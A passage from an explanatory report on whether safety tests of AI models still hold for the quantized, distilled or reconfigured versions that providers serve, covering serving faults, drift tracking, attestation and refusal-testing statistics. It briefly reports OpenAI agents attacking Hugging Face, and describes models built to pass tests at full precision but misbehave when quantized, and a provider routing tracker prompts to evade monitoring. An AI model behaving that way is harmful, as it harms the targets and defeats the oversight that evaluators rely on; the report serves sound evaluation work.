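His comment probably means that the price cut involved no quantization. It doesn't show which precision OpenAI used for o3 before the cut, or whether OpenAI ran its safety tests at that precision, and OpenAI did not disclose o3's precision to the transparency index. The promise about names still helps customers know which ones should stay fixed.

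OpenAI has continued to make its models cheaper to run. The Information's *OpenAI Discovers New Way to Cut Inference Costs in Half* (2026) describes undisclosed optimisations that cut the cost by more than half. OpenAI attributes the savings on GPT-5.6 to better routing of requests, faster production software and improvements to the models themselves. These savings aren't evidence that OpenAI quantized its models, but any change to the serving software could accidentally alter a model's answers.

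### Three faults in serving Claude

Anthropic found three such accidents after users complained about Claude in August 2025. It serves Claude on Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon Trainium chips, each of which needs its own software. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the faults overlapped and affected different models and platforms.

| Fault | Effect | Models and dates | Share of requests |
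|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Sent requests to servers set up for conversations of up to a million tokens | Sonnet 4, from 5 August until fixes in September | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Output corruption | Gave high probability to tokens that should be rare, such as Thai characters in an English answer | Opus 4 and 4.1, 25–28 August; Sonnet 4, 25 August–2 September | Not published |
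| Compiler bug | Could remove the most likely token from consideration | Haiku 3.5, late August–4 September; possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | Not published |

The routing error affected some users more than others, because once a server of the wrong type had handled a request, it was likely to handle the follow-ups too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. On Amazon Bedrock, the share of misrouted Sonnet 4 requests peaked at 0.18%, and on Google's Vertex AI it stayed below 0.0004%. The other two faults affected only Anthropic's own service. Customers using the same model therefore got answers of different quality on different platforms, even though Anthropic aims for equal quality on all of them.

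The third fault began because Claude computes the probability of each possible next token in 16 bits, but the TPU's compiler converted some later operations to 32 bits. Two parts of the program could then identify different tokens as the most likely, and the most likely token sometimes disappeared from the list of candidates. Anthropic worked around the problem in December 2024. In August 2025 it rewrote the code and removed the workaround, which exposed a separate bug in a fast, approximate method of finding the most likely tokens. This method sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

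A fault like this could affect refusals, because a model's first few tokens largely determine whether it refuses. If the first token of a refusal has a 95% probability and the software drops it, the model samples from the remaining 5%, which may include tokens that begin a compliant answer. Anthropic published no refusal rates for the affected requests, so it isn't known whether the fault changed any refusals.

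Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and a trial release to a small group, but these checks missed the faults. Anthropic says this was partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a corrupted token does not always spoil the final answer, and partly because it relied too much on noisy evaluations. The small share of affected requests made the faults even harder to detect in noisy results. When the routing error affected 0.8% of requests, it could have lowered an average score by at most 0.8 percentage points, even if every misrouted answer had failed. In the worst hour, if misrouted requests failed 10 percentage points more often than others, the average would have fallen by 1.6 points.

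Privacy controls also limited which conversations Anthropic's engineers could read, so they had trouble reproducing what users reported. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. That would test the served version directly, though Anthropic didn't mention testing refusals.

Anthropic also denied a common suspicion, saying, "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load." Outsiders can't verify this, but the faults the company described were accidents, so they don't contradict the denial. One of them did get worse because of load management. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic balances traffic between servers sent many more requests to the wrong ones.

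### Claude Code in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic attributed another series of complaints, this time about Claude Code, to three changes in the product. It said the API was unaffected (*An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*).

The first change came on 4 March, when Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because the model's reasoning sometimes took so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's own tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results on most tasks but much shorter waits. Users objected, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

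The second was a bug that lasted from 26 March to 10 April. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, Anthropic had meant to delete the model's old reasoning once. Instead, the software deleted it at every later turn, so the model kept losing its reasons for earlier decisions.

The third change, made on 16 April, added an instruction to the system prompt telling the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and normally at most 100 in its final answer. Anthropic had found no loss of quality in several weeks of internal testing. When it later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

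Anthropic's staff often used a different build of Claude Code from the public one, and two unrelated internal changes hid the deletion bug from them. The company has promised to have more staff use the exact public build and to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to the system prompt. In its account of these faults, too, it said that it never intentionally degrades its models. This is consistent with the lower default effort only if "models" means the weights and the servers that run them, not the product's settings.

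Users had noticed the decline without knowing its cause. Stella Laurenzo compared Claude Code's behaviour over time in 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. InfoQ (2026) reports that she found the model reasoned less and started editing code before doing enough research. Anthropic's explanation fits many of these symptoms but doesn't confirm all her claims. Her records were good evidence of a change but not of its cause, because a smaller or quantized model could have produced similar symptoms.

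### Why identical weights give different answers

Even at temperature 0, an unchanged service can answer the same question differently from one day to the next, because the order in which a chip adds numbers can vary, and that order affects the rounding. Suppose a chip rounds each sum to three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, then adds the second 4 and gets 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds that to 1,010.

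Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that a language model's output for the same prompt can vary even with random sampling turned off, mainly because the server processes requests in batches of different sizes. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server. Engineers often attribute the variation to the order in which a chip's many processors happen to finish their work, but that explanation is mostly wrong for language models, because the programs that generate text give identical results for an identical batch of requests.

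*The Unseen Variable* describes a demonstration in which the 235-billion-parameter model Qwen3 answered one prompt 1,000 times at temperature 0 and produced 80 different texts. With programs that add numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. Such programs can be slower, particularly for small batches.

Server load can therefore change an answer even when a company keeps its promise not to lower quality because of load. These changes have no obvious tendency to make answers worse, but anyone tracking a model has to look for shifts larger than this variation. If a developer served its model with fixed-order programs on identical hardware and software, outsiders could detect changes much more easily, because any difference at temperature 0 would mean something had changed in the system.

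### Tracking a service through token probabilities

The cheapest way to track a service uses its token probabilities. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" to a service again and again, and each time requested one token of output with the log-probabilities of the most likely candidates. These fluctuate slightly even when the model stays the same, so the researchers average each token's log-probability over several calls. They then compare two periods with

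S = (1/n) · Σ | a(i) − b(i) |

where n is the number of different tokens, and a(i) and b(i) are the average log-probabilities of token i in the first and second period. If two tokens averaged -0.10 and -2.40 last month and -0.16 and -2.00 this month, S is (0.06 + 0.40)/2, or 0.23. To find out whether chance could produce a value that large, the software shuffles the calls from both periods, splits them at random into two new groups and computes S again, many times over.

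Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on five open models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They made 58 altered versions of each by fine-tuning it, removing weights or adding random noise. The table compares the method with Gao and colleagues' equality test and with repeated algebra questions. The detection score is the probability that a test gives a higher value to an altered version than to the original, so guessing would score 0.5.

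| Method | Detection score | Cost of hourly sampling for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Equality test on longer answers | 0.670 | $146 |

The method detected changes as small as a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, but all three tests had difficulty detecting LoRA fine-tuning, which alters a model much less. None of the altered versions was quantized. Random noise resembles rounding error in some ways, but the method's ability to detect a switch from 16 bits to 8 has not been measured.

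The researchers also tested 189 live endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. That is over 4,500 tests a day, so a 5% false-alarm rate would produce more than 200 false alarms daily. They therefore reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. An S of 1.0 means that the tokens' probabilities typically changed by a factor of about 2.7, so many smaller changes would have gone unreported.

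They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. The other three were in closed models, including Grok 4 on xAI's own service and GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure. OpenAI's 19 endpoints had none in a combined 6.9 years of tracking. At the average rate across all providers (0.86 changes per endpoint per year), they would have had about six. This supports OpenAI's claim that its named API models stay fixed, at least for large changes.

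The researchers contacted four providers, and none confirmed what had changed. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Some alarms may have had trivial causes. At one endpoint, the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a small change in how the software converts tokens to text.

### Services that return only text

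Many closed models can't be tracked this way. Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach on OpenRouter returned log-probabilities. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that in March 2025, OpenAI's API gave log-probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens and Anthropic's gave none. Providers can also restrict access later. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which made one-token checks impossible there, though not on OpenAI's own API.

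Text alone reveals much less about precision. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish the answers of 16-bit models from those of their 8-bit versions, using 10,000 training examples per version. The models had 7 to 72 billion parameters. Accuracy stayed between 48% and 52%, no better than guessing, although similar classifiers distinguished unrelated models about 98% of the time. Asking a model directly doesn't work either, since fewer than 5% of the answers about size or quantization were reliable.

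A provider that wanted to hide a change could also recognise the tracker's prompts and send only those to the original model. Trackers that always use the same prompt, such as the letter "x", are especially easy to recognise. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes another inexpensive method for services that don't return log-probabilities. It uses only the first token of each answer, because every later token depends on the ones before it.

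Benchmark scores are easier to interpret but expensive to collect every day. DailyBench, an independent tracker, tested five models four times a day on a version of HELM Lite, a set of general capability tests. Chauvin and colleagues report that DailyBench stopped after 40 days because running it cost $5 a day.

In the best-known study of drift, from 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared versions of ChatGPT on several benchmarks and found that its behaviour had changed. Chauvin and colleagues object that these were explicitly different versions, so the study did not test whether a model under one fixed name stays the same. It is still a useful warning that an update can change answers in unexpected ways.

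### Tracking refusals

Neither the log-probability tracker nor DailyBench measures refusals. If the log-probabilities of the next token after "x" shift, the model's refusals may or may not have changed. The service can also become less safe without such a shift. For example, a developer could loosen a safety classifier that runs outside the model, or change a system prompt that it uses only in its app. In 2025, users of the social network X received a version of Grok with a modified system prompt on three occasions. xAI blamed two of these on rogue employees and one on a bad update. A tracker that sent its requests to Grok's API would not necessarily have detected these changes.

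A safety tracker would have to send harmful requests regularly and compare the answers over time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the refusal rate from 98% to 96%, it would need about 1,140 requests in each period. Sending that many every hour would be expensive, but a log-probability tracker could run continuously and trigger the full safety test whenever it found a change. Chauvin and colleagues suggest using their method as an inexpensive first check before a more thorough investigation. Regular safety tests would still be needed to catch changes outside the model.

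### Proof of what is served

A provider could also prove which model it is running, for example with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a computation used particular weights without revealing them. This would suit closed models, but it is far too slow for ordinary use. The zkLLM system takes several minutes to generate a proof for a 13-billion-parameter model, and the leading commercial models are probably much larger.

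TOPLOC, another system, needs much less computation. The provider records a short fingerprint of the model's internal computations, and someone who has the weights can repeat the computation and compare the results. The comparison tolerates small numerical differences, such as those from batching. For a closed model, only the developer or an auditor with access to the weights could do this check.

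The third approach relies on trusted hardware. A chip with a trusted execution environment can measure the software and weights loaded into a protected area and sign the result with a key built into the chip. Customers can then check the signature. This process, called attestation, slows a model down much less than a zero-knowledge proof does, but it requires particular hardware and the provider's cooperation. Cai and colleagues considered it promising in 2025, but they focused on tests that auditors could run through existing APIs.

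Attestation would show that a service runs the tested version only if the developer also published a fingerprint of the exact weights, precision and settings used in its safety tests. Even then, a service with the same weights could behave differently. None of Anthropic's six faults and product changes in 2025 and 2026 involved new weights, so a fingerprint of the weights alone would have stayed the same through all of them.

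## When can a test of one version stand in for a test of another?

When the served version differs from the tested one, a developer can either test the served version too or argue that the earlier results still apply. That argument can work for tests of dangerous capabilities, because compressing a model rarely gives it new ones. But refusals, honesty and resistance to jailbreaks can get worse as a model loses capability, so a developer has to test them on the served version, using thousands of prompts to detect small changes. Most of the evidence on refusals comes from open models of a few billion parameters, though some of the evidence on ordinary benchmarks covers models of up to 405 billion.

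### The upper-bound argument

Suppose tests show that a full model can't help a novice make a biological weapon. A quantized copy has the same training and slightly less precise weights, so it presumably can't help either. If so, the full model's result is an upper bound on what the copy can do, and the developer can skip an expensive test.

Google makes a version of this argument when it reuses Pro results for its Flash models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026) again relies on results from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Flash-Lite is based on an earlier Flash-Lite model rather than on Pro, so the argument depends on how Flash-Lite's abilities compare with Pro's, and the model card gives no figures for that comparison. However, Google tested Flash-Lite itself for content safety. Compared with the previous Flash-Lite, violations of Google's policies in text fell by 8.14 percentage points,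 while unjustified refusals rose by 5.32 points.

The upper-bound argument has three premises:

1. The tests brought out nearly the best performance that anyone could get from the full model.
2. Nothing that happened after the tests gave the served version new skills or restored ones that the developer had removed.
3. The served version's lower running cost doesn't let users succeed through many attempts where the tests found failure.

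### Getting the full model's best performance

A test score shows only that a model can do at least that well, since a better prompt, better tools or more time might raise it. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 50. The full model scores 40 in testing but could reach 55 with better tools. A quantized copy that is 2 points weaker could still reach 53 with the same tools, which is above the danger level even though the copy is less capable than the original.

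This is a practical problem in cybersecurity. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, explains that letting a model use more tokens in a test used to make little difference, because many models soon got stuck. Since November 2025, the institute has found that recent models can make productive use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens. A developer that tested its full model with an ordinary token limit may therefore have set the upper bound too low for every version of it.

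### Training and recovered knowledge

If a developer trains a compressed model further, the model may learn skills the original lacked. Even training on a harmless subject can add dangerous skills. For example, getting better at programming can also make a model more helpful for cyberattacks.

Quantization can restore a capability that the developer tried to remove, without any further training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, took models that had learned BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels and trained them to forget the text. With unlearning methods designed to keep the model useful, the models retained an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit quantization. The quantization methods AWQ and GPTQ restored about as much as plain rounding. Quantizing to 8 bits, which makes the rounding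 steps 16 times smaller, changed little.

Testing a model before unlearning gives a valid upper bound on the knowledge left in its unlearned 4-bit copy. On a measure of how much of the novels' text a model could reproduce, the original model scored 99.8. After one method of unlearning, the score was 13.0 at full precision and 75.6 at 4 bits, so a developer that tested only the unlearned model at full precision would wrongly conclude that its 4-bit copy lacked the knowledge too. Developers can apply the same principle to refusals by measuring dangerous capabilities on a helpful-only version, as OpenAI did with o3.

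Better unlearning methods can reduce the problem. Zhang and colleagues proposed making larger changes to selected parts of the network, and in one test this kept the 4-bit score at 16.4, close to the full-precision score of 16.6. But with another unlearning method, their fix cut the model's score on a truthfulness test from 35.1 to 0.2. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) improved on this fix in tests with Llama 2 7B. *KUDA* (2026) tested its method on WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, and found that its models' ability to use such knowledge was about as low at 8 or 4 bits as at 16.

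Researchers have also built models that pass safety tests at full precision and misbehave once quantized, so no full-precision test is a guarantee.

### Cheaper attempts

Compressed models cost less to run, so the same money buys more attempts. The security company Irregular argues in *When Success Rates Mislead* that when a model shows a capability only some of the time, the main barrier can be the cost of running it enough times to succeed.

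Suppose the full model completes a cyberattack in 2% of attempts at $10 each, and the compressed version in 1.5% at $4 each. The compressed version succeeds less often, but each success costs an average of $267 instead of $500. An attacker with $1,000 would have an 87% chance of at least one success with the full model and a 98% chance with the compressed one. This assumes that attempts are independent and that the attacker can tell which ones worked. Telling which attempts worked is often easy when breaking into a computer and much harder when making a pathogen.

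A developer can allow for this by testing the full model with as many attempts as a user could afford with the served version, which in this example means 250 instead of 100. According to the talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a capability that first appears in the leading models quickly becomes much cheaper to use, so a limit based on what users can afford this year may be too low next year.

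### Why the argument doesn't cover behaviour

Refusing a harmful request takes both the ability to recognise it and a trained tendency to decline, and compression can weaken either. A less capable model may not notice that a request for a chemist's dialogue in a story is really a request for a recipe. It may also fail to help with a harmful request written in code because it can't understand it. A compressed version's refusal rate can therefore be higher or lower than the full model's. In Kadadekar's experiments, for example, refusals fell by as much as 68 points in versions whose quality scores had held up.

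A full model's honesty score does not limit how often its compressed version makes false statements. A compressed model that has lost some facts but still answers as confidently as before will be wrong more often.

The main reply is that ordinary quantization usually leaves safety behaviour intact. In *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, Prasad and Pal (2026) tested nine models from six families at 16 bits, at 8 bits with GPTQ and at 4 bits with AWQ. They collected about 322,000 responses and had six models judge them. At 4 bits, the rate of successful attacks stayed the same or fell for seven of the nine models. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, the weakest model to begin with, whose rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

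This is a good reason to expect a quantized copy of a well-aligned model to behave much like the original, but not to skip the test, because developers can't reliably identify the exceptions beforehand. AWQ also produced three of Kadadekar's hidden-danger versions, including two made from Llama models. Prasad and Pal had about 2,000 responses for each combination of model, precision and temperature, so they could easily have missed a rise in failures from 0.1% to 0.2%.

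Their results also show why a test at temperature 0 can't always stand in for one at a higher temperature. At temperature 1.0, their measure of unstable decisions reached 53% for vulnerable models, even where the average rate of successful attacks changed only modestly. Lower precision and higher temperature did not systematically worsen each other's effects, so developers may not need to test every combination of the two.

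### Equal averages and changed answers

Two versions of a model can each refuse 950 of the same 1,000 harmful requests and still disagree on 40 of the 1,000, if each refuses 20 that the other complies with.

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) called changes like these "flips". It found that quantization usually changed a model's accuracy by no more than 2 points, although up to 13.6% of the answers flipped.

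A compressed model can score about the same as its original and still get different questions right. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) examined 1,707 published comparisons between compressed models and their originals, which had 1.3 to 405 billion parameters. In the median comparison, accuracy changed by 2.2 points, but 12% of the answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. In 128 of the 145 comparisons with identical scores, the two models got different questions right. These were general benchmarks, so the figures can't be used to predict how often compression will change whether a model refuses a request.

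Some flips occur without any compression, so a flip isn't necessarily a sign of damage. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection to measuring degradation by the number of flips. The variation in serving that makes an unchanged model give different answers can also change whether it refuses. A tester can measure this by running the original twice. If the two runs differ on 30 of the 1,000 requests, the 40 flips are only slightly more than normal.

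The number of flips also doesn't show whether a model got better or worse. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) compared two ways of pruning Gemma 3 4B that changed nearly the same share of its decisions. One lowered the model's accuracy on mathematics problems by 33.3 points, and the other raised it by 4.8. When a tester can run both models, the paper still recommends counting flips over measuring the divergence between the models' probabilities, because counting flips takes no more work.

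Safety also depends on which requests flip. If the 20 new answers explain how to make weapons and the 20 new refusals concern mild insults, the served version is more dangerous even though its refusal rate is the same. Testers can detect this by recording flips in each direction for each category of harm.

### How many prompts a test needs

Suppose the tested version answers 1% of harmful requests, and a tester wants to be able to detect a served version that answers 2%. If each version gets its own random sample, the number of prompts for each is

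n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

where p and q are the two failure rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With p = 0.01 and q = 0.02, each version needs about 2,300 prompts.

A version that passes every prompt in a test may still fail on others. If its true failure rate is r, the chance that it gets through 3,000 prompts without a failure is (1 − r)³⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% when r is about 0.1%. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%, but at that rate 10 million similar requests would still produce about 10,000 failures. Kadadekar used 468 safety prompts for each version. If a version had no failures on that many prompts, the limit would be about 0.64%. These limits apply only to requests like those in the test, and people who want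 to misuse a model will look for different ones.

Sending the same prompts to both versions usually makes a test more sensitive, because it removes the variation that comes from some requests being harder to refuse than others. Kübler and colleagues recommend a version of McNemar's test, which uses only the prompts on which the two versions disagree. If compression has no overall effect, each disagreement is equally likely to go in either direction.

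Suppose the original model refuses 950 of 1,000 requests and the served version refuses 930, with 30 refusals lost and 10 gained. If each of those 40 changes were equally likely to go either way, the chance of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would be about 0.2%. A tester who compared only the two totals would get a probability of about 6% and might dismiss a real loss as chance.

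When Kübler and colleagues quantized the key-value cache and attention of Llama 3.1 8B, its accuracy fell by 0.79 points. By the paired test, a fall this large would occur by chance less than one time in 50,000. It would not have been detectable in a comparison that treated the two scores as independent.

They also recommend leaving out questions that are unlikely to flip, and cut one large benchmark almost in half while keeping most of the flips. A safety tester could likewise leave out requests that every version refuses and test more borderline ones instead. The refusal rate on the remaining requests would be unusually low, so it would be useful only for comparing versions.

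Pairing helps less when failures are rare. Suppose the response changed from refusal to compliance on 1.5% of prompts and from compliance to refusal on 0.5%. A paired test would then need about 1,570 prompts to detect a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 2%, compared with 2,300 for an unpaired test.

### Showing that two versions are close enough

If a test finds no significant difference, the versions may be equally safe, or the test may have been too small to detect a difference. To show that the versions are close enough, the tester has to choose a margin before the test, which is the largest acceptable difference. An equivalence test then checks whether the data rule out a larger difference in either direction. The usual method is to calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference and call the versions equivalent only if the whole interval lies within the margin.

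In the example with 20 flips each way in 1,000 prompts, the interval runs from about -1.04 to +1.04 percentage points. The tester could declare the versions equivalent with a margin of 2 points but not with a margin of 1. Choosing the margin after seeing this result would defeat the purpose of the test, because a tester could declare almost any two versions equivalent by picking a wide enough margin.

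Singh gives a formula for planning such a test:

n = [ (1.645 + 0.842) · √f / m ]²

Here f is the share of prompts that flip and m is the margin. The formula gives the number of prompts needed for an 80% chance of confirming equivalence if the true difference is zero, and the test needs more if there is a difference. The table applies the formula to a case where 4% of prompts flip.

| Margin | Prompts sent to both versions |
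|---|---|
| 2 percentage points | About 620 |
| 1 percentage point | About 2,470 |
| 0.1 percentage points | About 247,000 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of prompts needed. A 2-point margin may be reasonable for a mathematics benchmark, but it is far too wide for rare and serious failures. If the tested version fails 1% of the time, a served version that fails almost 3% of the time is still within the margin. Confirming that the difference is much smaller than that can take more prompts than most safety benchmarks contain.

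A developer that only wants to know whether the served version is less safe can use a non-inferiority test, which checks whether that version is worse than the full model by more than a set margin. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) applies this test to programming, with a margin of 3 percentage points, or about 16 of 542 tasks. At 4 bits, a 3-billion-parameter model passed easily, but models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters narrowly missed the 5% significance level. For those two, the test couldn't rule out a loss of more than 3 points, but it didn't show that there was one. A developer that used such a test for refusals of harmful requests would also need to test harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything would pass the first test.

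Published claims that a compressed model matches its original rarely meet this standard. Singh examined 16 such claims from research papers, model cards and vendors' documentation. No numerical margin had been set in advance for any of them, and the individual answers for the tasks behind them had not been released, so readers couldn't count the flips themselves. The claims concerned quality, and Singh does not call any of them false. Kadadekar used small percentage bands as practical limits but did not run a formal equivalence test.

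A successful test applies only to the exact file tested. Singh made GPTQ and AWQ versions of the same models five times, each time using a different random sample of calibration text from the same source. In five of eight comparisons, changing the sample reversed which method scored higher. A host that makes its own 4-bit AWQ version of a model therefore can't rely entirely on tests of someone else's version.

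### Screening before testing

With many versions to check, a developer could use a cheap screen to decide which ones need full safety tests. Kadadekar's index of refusal wording, called the Refusal Template Stability Index, is one such screen. Its four features are:

- the share of refusals that start with the model's most common opening
- the number of different openings relative to the number of refusals
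- how evenly the refusals are spread over those openings (their entropy)
- the average length of a refusal in tokens

For each feature, Kadadekar measures the change from the original model and scales it from 0 to 1 across all the quantized versions. The index is a weighted sum of the four results, with more weight for features that correlated more strongly with lost refusals. A score below 0.10 means low risk, and a score of 0.40 or more means high risk. The GPTQ version of Llama 3.2 1B, which lost the most refusals, scored 0.43. Its share of refusals with the most common opening fell by 33.5 percentage points, and its average refusal grew by about 68 tokens.

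The index flagged all ten dangerous versions, which were the nine hidden-danger versions and a 2-bit version of Mistral 7B that narrowly missed the definition of hidden danger. The best single feature, the number of different openings, flagged nine of the ten.

With only ten cases, the true detection rate could be as low as 72%. Kadadekar also left out each version in turn, recalculated the weights from the other 44 and scored the one left out. This produced the same ten detections. It still isn't a test on outside data, and Kadadekar found no other public release with what such a test would need, the full refusals of several compressed versions of one model. The index would also need recalibrating for models of 13 billion parameters or more, longer conversations and other languages.

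The index also saves only a limited amount of testing. All 11 AWQ and GPTQ versions scored above the low-risk cutoff, so it would have saved none for those formats. The 23 low-risk versions were all in GGUF, and even there testers must measure each version's refusals to compute the index, so they mostly save the work of judging the answers and running other safety tests. Kadadekar does not treat a low score as evidence that a version is safe.

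### What retesting costs

Full safety tests of small models are already cheap. Kadadekar used about 35 GPU-hours to generate answers for the safety tests of all 51 combinations of model and format, and about 15 more to run the main AI judge. Each version therefore took about one GPU-hour, which cost less than a dollar at the $0.77 an hour Kadadekar paid to rent a GPU. Each version answered 953 prompts, about half of them general knowledge questions. At the same rate, the 2,300 prompts needed to detect a rise from 1% to 2% would take about two and a half GPU-hours. A model 100 times larger might need 100 times as much computation, but a company that can serve such a model could still afford the test.

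Testing models as agents costs more because each task can take many steps. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* puts the cost of running nine models on nine benchmarks at $40,000, or about $490 per model per benchmark. The speaker in the talk on the falling cost of AI capabilities estimates that thorough and timely evaluation of new capabilities could cost millions of dollars a year.

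The most realistic tests of dangerous capabilities also need people. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes trials in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with access to the model and some without. A developer could hardly repeat such a trial for every precision it serves, so it has good reason to use the upper-bound argument for these tests. It has much less reason to reuse old refusal results, since it can rerun refusal tests automatically on each served version.

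## Do safety frameworks and laws require tests of the served version?

Safety frameworks and laws generally require developers to assess a "model", without specifying the precision at which to test it. A developer that tests a model at 16 bits and serves it at 4 bits therefore usually has to repeat the tests only if it has reason to think the change increased the risk. A distilled model is more likely to need its own assessment, but the developer can often base much of that assessment on the larger model's results.

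To see how the rules apply, suppose a developer runs all its safety tests on a large model at 16 bits, then serves a 4-bit version and sells a smaller model distilled from the original. The 4-bit version is no more capable than the original but refuses fewer harmful requests. The distilled model scores lower than the original on every capability test, and nobody has measured how often it refuses harmful requests.

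Most of these rules concern only catastrophic harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for instance, defines severe harm to include a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It would rarely matter under these rules if the 4-bit version became more willing to write insults or help with petty fraud.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself. Version 2, from April 2025, applies to any new or updated deployment that has "a plausible chance of reaching a ..." and whose risks OpenAI has not already addressed in a safeguards report. The examples include every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, but only those distilled models with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability".

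According to a footnote, versions that OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or quantizes from a model below the High threshold "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures", unless OpenAI has reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. In the example, if the original was below High, the developer could release both the 4-bit version and the distilled model without new safeguards.

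OpenAI's own framework gives a reason to doubt this upper-bound argument. Although OpenAI tests models at their most capable settings and with refusals almost entirely removed, it regards any single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model can do. OpenAI says it reassesses its evaluations as these testing techniques improve, which reduces the problem if it also applies the new results to the versions it has already released.

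The exception for unexpected gains is also somewhat circular, because an unexpected gain is the reason to test the model, but a developer usually discovers such a gain by testing. Ordinary benchmarks could provide a warning, since most developers already run them on every release.

The footnote doesn't exempt versions of a model rated High or above. This limits its use for OpenAI's current models, because GPT-6 Sol and Luna are rated High in cybersecurity and, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Astra is rated Critical. Before OpenAI deploys a High model, its safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI may rely on training the model to refuse and to resist jailbreaks as one safeguard, and must measure how well each safeguard works.

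If the developer in the example relied on refusals for a High model, measuring them at 16 bits would overstate how well the 4-bit version was protected. OpenAI doesn't specify the precision at which to measure refusals, but it requires the safeguards to be sufficient for the proposed deployment. This most naturally means that the evidence has to hold for the served version. OpenAI could also rely more on account monitoring or on classifiers outside the model, which quantizing the model wouldn't change.

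The framework can also apply again to an existing model if OpenAI significantly changes how it deploys the model and the earlier reports are "no longer reasonably applicable". The framework's examples are allowing users to fine-tune the model, releasing its weights and adding significant new features. A change of precision isn't among them. When it is unclear whether the framework applies, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides.

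OpenAI has tightened its procedures since its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and in August it was preparing another version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). However, the new procedures it has described mostly concern stages before serving. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes structured safety documentation before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI also requires a safety review when a model moves from research to internal use and from internal use to public release. Reducing a model's precision after the last review doesn't move it to a new stage, so this rule alone wouldn't require another review.

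### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic relies more on regular reports than on tests of each release. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers "all publicly deployed models" as of a date no more than 30 days before publication and includes capability and alignment evaluations for each model.

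The distilled model in the example would have to appear in the next Risk Report. If the developer released it the day after one report's coverage date, the next report might not come out for about seven months. The policy requires an earlier analysis only if the new model is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks Anthropic has already analysed publicly. A distilled model that is weaker than its teacher wouldn't meet that condition, even if its refusals were much worse. Anthropic also publishes system cards when it releases models, so the public might not have to wait for the Risk Report, but the policy doesn't specify what a system card must contain.

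Anthropic expects to analyse similar models together, "with appropriate justification", so it could group the distilled model with the original and explain why the same conclusions apply. That explanation would be fairly strong for dangerous capabilities, where the distilled model scored lower, but weak for alignment, because nobody has measured how the distilled model behaves.

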